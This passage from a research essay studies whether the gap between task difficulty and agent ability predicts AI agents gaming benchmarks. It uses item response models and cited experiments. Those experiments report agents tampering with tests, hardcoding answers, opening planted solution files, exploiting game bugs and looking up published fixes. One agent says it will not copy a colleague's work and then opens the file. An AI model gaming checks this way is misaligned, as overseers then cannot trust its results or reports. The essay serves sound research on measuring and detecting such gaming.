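The same trials show that pass rates can be poor measures of ability when agents game tests. In the final trials of Bercovich and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each passed about 70% of the time, but GPT-5.4 passed honestly in 9% of its runs and Gemini in just under 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed in 87% of its runs, and honestly in 42%. The honest pass rates are not good measures of ability either, since an agent that follows an instruction to cheat may never try to solve the task.

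Evidence on ordinary runs comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and a model called Composer. The bugs that agents must fix in SWE-bench already have published fixes, so an agent can sometimes find the fix instead of working one out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares scores in a standard setup with scores in a strict one, where Cursor removed the repository's history and blocked most internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

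If all the tasks were equally difficult, each of the two large drops would correspond to about 0.9 units of ability. The real shift is probably larger, because the same change in ability moves the overall pass rate less when difficulties vary. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 Max by 79.2% to 76.3% in the standard setup but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% in the strict one. Some of these drops may have causes other than gaming, since blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation.

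### Tasks that look hard because they are faulty

Faulty tasks cause the opposite error. An agent may fail because a file is missing, because the tests reject correct solutions, or because the environment crashes. Suppose an agent with θ = 0 attempts an easy task with β = −2, which it would normally pass 88% of the time. If the environment crashes in half of the runs, the recorded pass rate is 44% and the estimated difficulty is 0.24, more than two units too high.

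Benchmark authors have an incentive to submit tasks that agents fail, and some create the difficulty artificially. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes Terminal-Bench contributors who start with instructions that work and remove words until the agent fails. Fixing a bug in a task sometimes turns it from very hard to very easy.

In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) checked how often apparently unsolvable tasks were faulty. The development records of Terminal-Bench 3 cover 639 tasks with recorded runs, 125 of which no agent had honestly passed. For each of these 125, they checked whether the task author's reference solution passed, whether infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures, and whether there was strong evidence that an exploit could pass the tests.

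| Result of the checks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems cause at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Only an exploit passes | 4 |
| The reference solution passes and the checks find no other fault | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

About a fifth of the tasks therefore had an identified fault, and another sixth were unresolved. The remaining 78 tasks are only candidates for real difficulty. For 53 of them, the evidence includes just one run of the reference solution, and a passing reference solution doesn't show that the tests would accept a different correct answer. The 125 tasks would also exclude any task that agents gamed unprompted, because Lue Chee Lip and colleagues count every pass in a run without instructions to cheat as honest.

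Agents failed two of the tasks on every attempt. On the first, the median of the 33 attempts produced about 275,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. On the second, infrastructure problems ended all 18 attempts before any substantial work. An item response model would give both tasks very high difficulties, but the agents never had a chance to game the second. Tasks like the second add cases to the data with a large estimated gap between difficulty and ability but no gaming, which makes any real link between the two look weaker.

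Other task faults could create a false link between difficulty and gaming. If the tests reject every honest solution, an agent can pass only by gaming them. In *EvilGenie*, Codex hardcoded answers far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. A model fitted to ambiguous tasks might estimate a large gap between their difficulty and the agent's ability. That gap would then appear to predict gaming, even though the bad specifications caused the gaming.

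Pass rates alone can't separate these cases. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also sorted 555 unmerged benchmark submissions by the main reason each was rejected. Agents passed the ambiguous tasks 17% of the time on average and the broken or unpredictable ones 18%, which are plausible rates for hard tasks. Tasks with tests that agents could game had a mean pass rate of 41%, which wouldn't look unusual either.

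The pattern of which agents pass can be more informative. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models on multiple-choice and preference questions to look for wrong answer keys. They fitted each question twice, once assuming that a strong enough model would always match the key (a ceiling of 1) and once assuming that it never would (a ceiling of 0), then ranked the questions by how much better the second version fitted. Among the top 200, 95% had wrong keys, according to labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after weighing several strong models' judgments. A statistical model without a ceiling parameter must attribute the same pattern to difficulty or discrimination, so a question with a wrong key can look hard. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) treats a low ceiling as a sign of a flawed question and an unusually high floor as a warning of contamination,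 where models may have seen the answers in training.

These methods probably work less well for agent tasks. Land and Bikel drop questions on which every general-purpose language model gives the same answer, which would also exclude completely broken agent tasks, since every agent fails them. On agent tasks, a curve could also fall because weaker agents game a task that stronger agents attempt honestly and fail.

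### Correcting the estimates

Someone who has audited the runs can count each gamed pass as a failure or drop it from the table. The better choice depends on what the agent would have done without the shortcut.

In the first example above, the agent games only when it would have failed. Counting its gamed passes as failures restores the honest pass rate of 12% and the true difficulty of 2. Dropping those runs gives a pass rate of 16%, which implies a difficulty of 1.64. If the agent instead games a random 30% of its runs, whether or not it could have done the task, dropping those runs restores the 12%. Counting them as failures gives a pass rate of 8% and a difficulty of 2.4.

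Overestimating difficulty this way is especially misleading because it can create the link between difficulty and gaming that a forecaster is looking for. For example, an agent with θ = 0 might game half of its runs on one task with β = 0 and none on another task with the same β. If gamed passes count as failures, the gamed task has a pass rate of 25% and an estimated difficulty of 1.1. The gap between difficulty and ability then seems to predict gaming, although the tasks are equally difficult.

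Cursor's results suggest that agents often take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved. An auditing agent that did not know which runs had passed found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Its pass rate was 87.1%, so these were about 55% of all runs. Counting them as failures would lower the pass rate to 32%, far below the model's 73% in the strict setup. Excluding them and keeping every failure would give 71%, which is close to the strict result. The match may be partly luck, because the model may also have looked up the fix in some failed runs.

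METR (2026) had to make the same choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Based on the relationship that Liu and colleagues found between human time and difficulty, those estimates are nearly four units of ability apart.

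Dropping the attempts gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. It also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about such a capable model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Repairing the tests and running the agents again avoids having to guess what they would have done. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses Terminal-Bench 2.1 because it contains fewer unknown exploits. Its maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review. Zeng and colleagues automated this kind of repair with a system that moves the tests to an environment the agent can't modify, then has a language model alternate between searching for exploits and fixing them. To check the repairs, they told a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. It succeeded in 69.9% of attempts before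 the repairs and 12.1% afterwards. When it could also read the test code, its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%. Repaired tasks would therefore make difficulty estimates more accurate, but some gamed passes would still distort them.

Repairs can also make a task harder by rejecting correct solutions. Zeng and colleagues guard against this by reviewing each change, replaying known solutions and having a fresh agent attempt the task. With these checks, Opus 5 passed 91.2% of ordinary attempts on the repaired tasks, compared with 93.1% on the originals. When the repairs were made without the checks, it passed only 71.2%. If the tasks were all equally difficult, a fall from 91.2% to 71.2% would look like a 1.4-unit increase in difficulty. One proposed repair accepted all 11 recorded solutions but excluded a file that a new, correct solution needed, and only the fresh agent's attempt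 revealed the mistake.

Hardening a task also makes its old results unusable, which means paying for new runs. The Terminal-Bench 3 records show $105,933 of spending on agents, or about $4 per run. At that price, running ten agents four times each on 89 tasks would cost roughly $15,000.

An easier option is to estimate difficulty from other agents' existing runs. Leaving out the agent being forecast prevents its gamed passes from lowering the difficulty estimates, but the bias remains if the other agents use the same shortcuts. Agents that rarely game are a safer choice. Opus 4.6's score barely dropped in Cursor's strict setup, so its results on those benchmarks should contain few gamed passes. But Jain found much more gaming in newer Claude models than in older ones, and older models are less likely to solve the hardest tasks. An agent that doesn't game and has a 12% chance of passing a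 task on each attempt has a 28% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, in which case its results would give no finite estimate of the task's difficulty.

Gaming can affect a difficulty prediction even when the prediction uses only the new task's contents and no results for it. Ge and colleagues trained their regression to reproduce difficulties fitted to recorded passes. If agents had gamed the tasks with weak tests, those tasks would have had low fitted difficulties, and the regression could have learned that weak tests make a task easy. It would then underestimate difficulty most on the new tasks that are easiest to game. This is a realistic concern because some of the regression's features describe the tests.

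Lue Chee Lip and colleagues instead tried estimating difficulty from the fewest output tokens used in any passing run, for each of 346 tasks that at least one agent had passed. The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for tasks they passed more often, and the measure separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.750. However, it depends on a single run per task, so one short gamed pass could make a hard task look easy. The researchers excluded tasks with suspect tests, but anyone studying gaming on those tasks would have to keep them.

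Human completion times are the cleanest substitute for fitted difficulty because they don't depend on what agents do, but they are imprecise. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, found that about 80% of researchers' estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true length. The other 20% would be off by more than about 1.7 units of difficulty on Liu and colleagues' scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about one unit of difficulty.

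Human times also measure only task difficulty. Calculating the gap between difficulty and ability still requires estimating the agent's ability from its own passes, and the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of more than 20 even though METR had set the task lengths without using any agent's results.

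## Why the difficulty gap might predict gaming

Even a perfect estimate of the gap between a task's difficulty and an agent's ability would be no use for forecasting gaming if agents gamed for unrelated reasons. The argument for a connection treats gaming as a choice between two ways of passing:

1. The agent seeks a pass.
2. Its chance of passing by honest work falls as the gap grows.
3. Its chance of passing through a shortcut does not.
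4. The shortcut therefore becomes more attractive, relative to honest work, as the gap grows.

The second premise is the Rasch model. An agent with θ = 1 has chances of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05 of honestly passing tasks with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. Suppose that a shortcut works 90% of the time on each task, and that the agent's reluctance to game lowers the shortcut's value by half a pass. The shortcut is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 passes, so the agent works honestly on the first task and games the other two. An agent with θ = 3 and the same reluctance has honest chances of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, so it games only the last task.

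Both agents switch to the shortcut at the same gap, ln(0.6/0.4) or about 0.41, where their chance of succeeding honestly falls to 0.4. A more reluctant agent, for which the shortcut is worth only 0.1, switches at a gap of about 2.2. If an agent's reluctance outweighs the shortcut's chance of working, the shortcut has negative value and the agent won't game at any gap. So even if the argument is right, predicting gaming from the gap also requires an assumption about propensity.

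The example ignores effort. Honest work on a hard task usually takes longer than a shortcut, so accounting for effort would strengthen the argument. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, suggests that agents take a shortcut more often when it is the easiest way to get a high score.

### Whether agents choose this way

If agents game in order to pass, raising the value of a pass should make them game more, because their reluctance would count for less. Roth and colleagues tested this with five models, telling some agents simply to win, others that they would be rewarded or punished for the result, and others that they would be replaced if they lost. The differences were small, and the Claude and Gemini models gamed less when the stakes were higher. Telling agents to follow the rules, or explicitly not to hack, reduced gaming in all five models. The argument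 predicts this if such instructions increase reluctance, so the claim that reluctance limits gaming has better support than the premise that agents game in order to pass.

An agent can also stop and report that it can't do the task. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gives agents impossible tasks and examines what makes them stop, escalate, reinterpret a constraint or carry on until they reach a forbidden shortcut. It treats persistence as a precursor of gaming, since an agent that keeps going after running out of honest options may start looking for loopholes.

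In the example above, an agent that valued stopping at 0.5 would never take a shortcut worth 0.4, however hard the task. This could explain why gaming fell sharply when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip tasks they couldn't solve. Stopping may also become more attractive as tasks get harder, because abandoning a clearly impossible task is easier to justify. If stopping were worth 0.3 on the middle task and 0.5 on the hardest, the agent with θ = 1 would game the middle task and give up on the hardest.

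The argument also depends on agents having some idea of their own chances. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their probability of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from the ones they would fail.

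In a second experiment, each model was offered a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. This supports the idea that models compare their options, at least when someone sets out the stakes and asks for a decision. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and both experiments ran with reasoning turned off, so current agents may judge their chances better.

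Agents can be very overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its work, when the true rate was 22%. On the item response scale, this error is about 2.5 units. An agent with θ = 1 that made the same error on every task would estimate its chances of success on the three example tasks at 0.97, 0.81 and 0.37. It would game only the hardest task, whereas an agent with accurate estimates would game two.

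If every agent overestimated its ability by the same amount on every task, gaming would start at a larger gap, but the gap would still correctly rank runs by how likely they are to involve gaming. If some agents are more overconfident than others, comparisons between agents fail because an overconfident agent would look like one with a low propensity to game.

Agents don't reliably learn their chances of success by failing. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chances after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

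Failures do seem to affect some models' internal activations. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or merging code, with no gaming in any of the stories. They recorded each model's internal activations on both kinds of story and took the average difference, which they call task badness. When they told the models that a fix had failed its tests for the Nth time, task badness rose with N until about the tenth failure.

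They then measured task badness while Qwen3.6-27B worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. Over the ten turns before the agent tampered with the tests, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size, but it rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs without tampering. The rise separated gamed runs from the others with an AUC of 0.77. Agents did not game at a fixed level of task badness, since 73% of the runs without gaming also reached the typical level of a gamed run at some point.

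Changing task badness artificially also changed how often the model gamed. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount cut gaming from 97% of runs to 39%. On another, adding the same amount raised it from 41% to 87%. These results don't fit the choice argument well, although they look like good evidence that struggling makes gaming more likely. With moderate changes in either direction, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, so it presumably saw almost no chance of honest success in any of these conditions. Yet its gaming rate varied widely. The changes instead affected how long it kept submitting honest fixes.

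The artificial changes were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so task badness probably explains only part of ordinary gaming. The pattern also varied between models, and in GPT-OSS-20B task badness was as high in honest failures as in gamed runs. For such a model, a large difficulty gap might predict failure without predicting which failures lead to gaming.

Habit could weaken the connection further. Roth and colleagues let agents play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. Agents often played several games before they first used the planted solution, but after that they almost always used it again. This might be habit or a sensible choice, since the agent has seen the shortcut work and no longer has to search for it. Either way, an agent's behavior in later games depends more on whether it has already found the planted solution than on how hard the next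 word is.

Agents don't always act on their stated reasons. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protein-design task in which a checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs. The agent then found a colleague's submission and wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy it because that would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file.

### Whether finding a shortcut takes ability

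The third premise, that the shortcut's chance of working does not depend on the gap, is probably the weakest, because a strong agent may be better at finding shortcuts as well as at solving the task honestly.

CheatBench can separate finding a shortcut from using it. Most of its environments contain a clue that leads to a reference answer, and an agent cheats only if it follows the clue, for example by reading the answer. Phan and colleagues compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer ones on the same tasks. The older models found fewer of the clues and acted less often on the ones they found, so they seem to have had both less ability and less propensity to game.

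*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a coding environment. Gaming appeared only in models above a certain size, once they showed measurable signs that they could predict what the evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. Safety behavior could partly suppress gaming even in models with this ability.

The difficulty of the shortcut also matters. Roth and colleagues hid the solution file in six ways, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys, and agents gamed less when the file was harder to reach. An agent's total chance of gaming therefore depends on at least two difficulties, the task's and the shortcut's, but an item response model fitted to passes is meant to measure only the task's.

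### Four possible curves

These possibilities imply different relationships between the gap and the gaming rate among all runs.

| Curve | What would produce it | What else the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The agent judges its chances accurately and always takes the better option | Almost no gaming below the agent's switching point and a steady rate above it |
| Rising | The agent's judgment is noisy, or it games only after an honest attempt fails | A gradual increase within a single agent's runs, leveling off at large gaps |
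| Hump-shaped | Weak agents can't find the shortcut, or agents give up on impossible tasks | Fewer shortcuts found, or more reports of failure, at the largest gaps |
| Flat | The agent games from habit wherever it finds a shortcut, or never games | Gaming as common on easy tasks as on hard ones |

Telling a threshold from a gradual rise requires a separate curve for each agent. Suppose three agents value a shortcut at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. They switch to gaming at difficulty gaps of about 0.4, 1.4 and 2.2. Their average gaming rate climbs from 0 to 100% in steps of a third. With more agents, the average would look like a smooth curve, even though each agent has a sharp threshold. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that models that never gamed its standard tasks gamed some harder versions, which would fit a threshold.

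Gaming could rise with the difficulty gap even if agents don't compare their options. An agent might always try honestly first, then game 30% of the time after failing, whatever the task. Its gaming rate among all runs would be 8% at a gap of −1, 22% at a gap of 1 and 29% at a gap of 3. The gap would predict gaming only because it predicts failure. In that case, the gaming rate among failed honest attempts would be constant, and every gamed pass would follow an honest attempt in the logs. An agent that compares its options would sometimes go straight to the shortcut on a hard task.

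For both kinds of agent, the rate of gaming should level off at large gaps. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 lowers the chance of solving the task honestly from 27% to 5%, but widening it from 3 to 5 lowers that chance only to about 1%. Further difficulty therefore gives the agent little extra reason to game.

A hump is harder to detect because difficulty estimates are worst on its falling side. If no agent has honestly passed the hardest tasks, a forecaster can't tell whether gaming peaks at a gap of 4 and has declined by a gap of 7. Experimenters can avoid this by setting the difficulty themselves, for example by adding disks to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They should also record whether each agent found the shortcut, used it or gave up, because an agent that saw no shortcut and one that declined to use it can produce the same final result.

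A flat curve would make the gap useless for forecasting. Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives some reason to expect a flat curve for certain agents, because Opus 4.8 Max often retrieved published fixes for bugs it could probably have fixed itself.

All of these comparisons take many runs. An experimenter needs about 120 runs at each difficulty to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gaming rate from 30% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs at each difficulty.

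### What a pure gap model commits to

The simplest way to turn the argument into a forecast is a logistic regression on the gap:

log-odds of gaming = c + k(β − θ).

Here c sets the overall level of gaming and k is the effect of one unit of gap. In this model, one extra unit of difficulty adds k to the log-odds of gaming, so one extra unit of ability must subtract k. Any model that uses only the gap, including one with a threshold or a hump, is similarly restricted, because it must give the same forecast for every agent-task pair with the same gap.

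This condition could easily fail because an agent has to find the shortcut before it can game the task. Suppose every task's shortcut has a difficulty of 1, so an agent of ability θ finds it with probability σ(θ − 1), and any agent that finds it games the task if the gap is above 0.41. The gaming rates below are for agents of different ability on one task, and for one agent on tasks of different difficulty.

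| Gap | Different agents, one task (β = 4) | One agent (θ = 1), different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 50% |

The same rule produced both sets of rates, but the first is hump-shaped and the second has a threshold. Under a pure gap model, they would be identical. A study that varies only the task or only the agent can't detect this difference.

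With data on many agents and tasks, a forecaster can easily test whether gaming depends only on the gap between difficulty and ability, by giving the two separate coefficients and checking whether they add up to zero. If difficulty had a coefficient of 0.8 and ability one of −0.2, for example, more able agents would game more at the same gap. If an agent with ability θ = 1 gamed 20% of its runs on a task with difficulty β = 2, an agent with θ = 3 would game about 45% of its runs on a task with β = 4.

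The test has to use log-odds, because equal effects on that scale look unequal in percentage points. An increase of 0.8 in the log-odds raises a gaming rate of 50% to 69%, but raises a rate of 2% only to about 4%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about pass rates. It also finds that logistic models handle rates near zero better than linear ones do, which matters here because gaming rates are often near zero.

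If gaming depended only on the gap between task difficulty and agent ability, it also wouldn't disappear as agents improved. An agent that gained two units of ability would game tasks two units harder as often as it used to game the easier ones. Gabor and colleagues found that models with higher solve rates generally gamed less on their contest problems, but they could not rule out that better models game harder tasks instead. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed far more than this trend would suggest, which the gap alone can't explain.

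The impossible tasks in *Breaking Bad* are a clearer counterexample. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used two tasks for their main tests, and no agent could honestly pass either, so the gap was effectively infinite for both. Without any artificial changes, the same model gamed one in 97% of runs and the other in 41%. Something else about the tasks must account for the difference, such as how easily the agent could excuse editing the test.

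### Giving each agent its own propensity

The obvious repair is to let agents differ in propensity. If αᵢ is the propensity of agent i, the model becomes

log-odds of gaming = αᵢ + k(β − θᵢ).

Because αᵢ and −kθᵢ are both constant for a given agent, we can estimate only their sum from data on gaming. If the agent has a record of gamed and honest runs, the forecast depends on that sum and the task's difficulty, and a separate estimate of ability doesn't improve it. Such an estimate helps only when the agent has no record. The forecaster must then assume a typical propensity, or predict one from similar agents, and use θ to adjust for how hard the tasks are for this agent.

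Adding a term for each task's opportunity would absorb difficulty in the same way. If someone has already estimated how often agents game a task, knowing its difficulty can't improve this kind of model's forecast. The gap is therefore most useful for new agents and new tasks.

Even with both extra terms, the model may be too simple. Each agent's propensity and ability shift its log-odds of gaming by the same amount on every task, so the model predicts that agents will have the same order of gaming rates on every task, apart from chance. In CheatBench, the order reversed between two kinds of task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of its knowledge-work runs and 2% of its board games, while Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 45% and 50%. These differences are too large to be luck. Differences in ability might explain them, if Fable is much better at chess and Go, but then each agent would need a separate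 ability for each kind of task. Phan and colleagues didn't estimate difficulty, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

Propensity also depends on the scaffold, so a forecaster can't safely apply an estimate from one scaffold to another. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark from its developer's own scaffold to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate across nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games.

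### Measuring propensity as a latent trait

Researchers have begun to estimate propensities much as they estimate abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that more ability is always better, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500.

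Each question therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a model with propensity φ answers well if φ lies between them:

P(success) = A σ(a(φ − l)) σ(a(u − φ)).

The first σ falls towards zero when the propensity is too low, and the second when it is too high. The slope a is steeper for narrow ranges, and A scales the curve so that its peak is always 1. In the money example, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale where higher values mean more caution. With a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 2 about 17%. If there is no upper limit, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

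Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied this to four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They prompted twelve models to show each propensity at different levels, and in most cases the estimates closely followed the prompted levels.

They also tested whether propensities help predict success. One predictor used ratings of the abilities each question required, and another also used ratings of the question's propensity limits. On six existing benchmarks, the extra ratings raised the average AUC by 0.019 when the predictor had seen no questions from the benchmark, and improved it for 10 of 12 models. When the predictor had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters often face new benchmarks, so the first result is encouraging,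 but the gain is small and is about predicting correct answers, not gaming. None of the four propensities measures gaming. The closest is answering beyond one's knowledge, which resembles making up a summary of a missing article but can happen without a test to exploit.

A larger collection doesn't fill this gap. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 multiple-choice questions covering 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism, but not gaming. They compared a language model's ratings of the questions with the intended limits, and 83% were within one level at both ends. They did not estimate any AI system's propensities, and they left agents to future work.

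The largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), fitted two-parameter models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, treating a safe response as a correct answer. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, handle risky health questions and tell the truth. None of them tests gaming, and all use single responses instead of agent runs.

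The results still suggest that a similar model of gaming would need more than one factor. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities across benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Refusing harmful requests and telling the truth were almost unrelated. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also warns that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and don't measure one underlying competence. A model's tendency to edit tests might likewise be unrelated to its tendency to look up published answers.

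Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks, because some questions separated models about ten times more sharply than others. If shortcuts vary in the same way, a fixed increase in propensity would greatly raise the gaming rate on some tasks and hardly change it on others.

A researcher could fit an item response model to gaming directly by planting a shortcut in each task and recording which agents use it, rather than which agents pass. The model would estimate each agent's propensity to game and how readily agents game each task. The researcher could then compare how readily agents game a task with its difficulty, estimated separately from honest runs.

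The main obstacle is the small number of agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split 192 models into two halves and compared the fits. Without priors, the 25 questions that separated models most sharply in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Priors raised these figures to 68% and 76%. CheatBench's main comparison has nine agents and Roth and colleagues' leaderboard has twelve, so a statistical model that estimates discrimination separately for each task would depend heavily on its priors.

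## Experiments that make the honest task harder

An experimenter can test whether difficulty causes gaming by making the honest task harder without changing the shortcut. If the same agent then games more often, neither its propensity to game nor the kind of task can explain the increase. However, few changes affect only the honest task.

### Harder games with the same shortcuts

Roth and colleagues ran this experiment with three of their text games. They made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and Tower of Hanoi by increasing the disks from three to seven. For the 15-Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, they increased the number of random shuffling moves from 5 to 50. Each game had five difficulty levels, and both planted shortcuts, the solution file and the bug, were available at every level. Each of five models played every level ten times, for a total of 750 games.

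Gaming rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten games are too few to estimate the rate precisely for one model at one level, since gaming in three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. The result is convincing mainly because the same pattern appeared across different models and games.

Some of the agents' written reasoning suggests that they considered their chances of winning honestly. In a Wordle game with two guesses, one agent read the source code before guessing and noted that it had only two attempts. It then planned to submit a single letter, because a bug fills in the rest of a short guess with letters from the secret word. In another game, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it was unlikely to deduce the word with one guess left and then searched the system files. These are selected examples, but we would not expect the first from an agent that games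 the test only after an honest attempt fails.

The harder levels also made the shortcut more valuable. An honest solution to Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 127 for seven. The bug lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one, so it can finish in 2n − 1 moves by piling all but the largest disk on the spare peg, moving the largest, and then moving the others back on top of it. This saves 2 moves with three disks and 114 with seven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the smaller number of moves as its reason for using the bug.

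An agent that could solve the seven-disk puzzle honestly might still game it to save work. The experiment therefore shows that gaming responds to the amount of honest work, but not necessarily to the chance of failing, which is all an item response model measures. More work usually means a higher chance of failing, but it might not for an agent that is reliable at long, tedious tasks.

When Roth and colleagues instead kept the Wordle game the same and hid the solution file better, gaming fell. In 30 runs at each level of concealment, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 both opened the file every time when the prompt gave its location, and never when they would have had to list the contents of their own folder to find it. A forecast based only on the difficulty gap would have given the same probability in both conditions.

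Opening the solution file reliably raised the agents' win rates, but exploiting a bug helped in some games and made little difference in others. The argument for the gap assumed that a shortcut has a fixed chance of working, which seems reasonable for the solution file but not for every bug.

### Standard and hard versions of longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests the same idea on tasks more like ordinary work, such as cleaning event logs, tracing a fault, speeding up a program or rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each step has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, plus changes such as adversarial inputs and stricter format requirements. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. Software checks each run's log for signs of gaming, such as reading the grader's private files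 or inventing the output of a skipped step.

All 13 models gamed the hard variants more often than the standard ones, with increases of 1.2 to 8.4 percentage points. If each model had been equally likely to game more or less often, all 13 would show increases about once in 8,000 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard variants but gamed 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

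The size of the effect looks very different on the log-odds scale that a logistic forecast uses. For o3, the gaming rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, so the odds of gaming rose from 0.134 to 0.244, an increase of 0.60 in the natural log of the odds. For GPT-4o, the increase was 1.55.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Increase in points | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 | 1.91 |
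| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 3.2 | 1.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 4.3 | 0.79 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 7.8 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 | 0.58 |

The agents with the largest increases in percentage points have the smallest increases in log-odds. This conflicts with a logistic model with a single slope k, which predicts the same increase in log-odds for every agent, even if each agent has its own propensity. If o3 had GPT-4o's log-odds increase of 1.55, it would have gamed 39% of the hard variants instead of 19.6%. With o3's increase, GPT-4o would have gamed 1.6% instead of 4.1%.

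Chance might explain some of this, because the lowest rates come from only a few gamed runs. GPT-4o's true rate on the standard variants could plausibly be 2.3%, which would make its increase match o3's. But all four models with standard rates between zero and 1% had increases of at least 1.5, while the seven with higher rates had increases of 0.8 or less. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a clean split. Giving each agent its own slope would fit the data better, but a forecaster would then need a record of each agent's gaming on both easy and hard tasks.

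Longer runs may explain much of the increase for the models that already gamed often. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of starting to game at every tool call. For o3, a rate of 11.8% over 12 calls implies a chance of about 1% per call, which gives 21% over 23 calls, close to the actual rate of 19.6%. The same calculation comes within three points of the actual rate for all seven models with higher rates. For GPT-4o, it predicts only 1.7%, less than half the actual rate. The calculation is rough because the numbers of calls are medians from successful honest runs. Still, it suggests that difficulty might raise gaming partly by giving agents more opportunities to game, without making them more inclined to do so.

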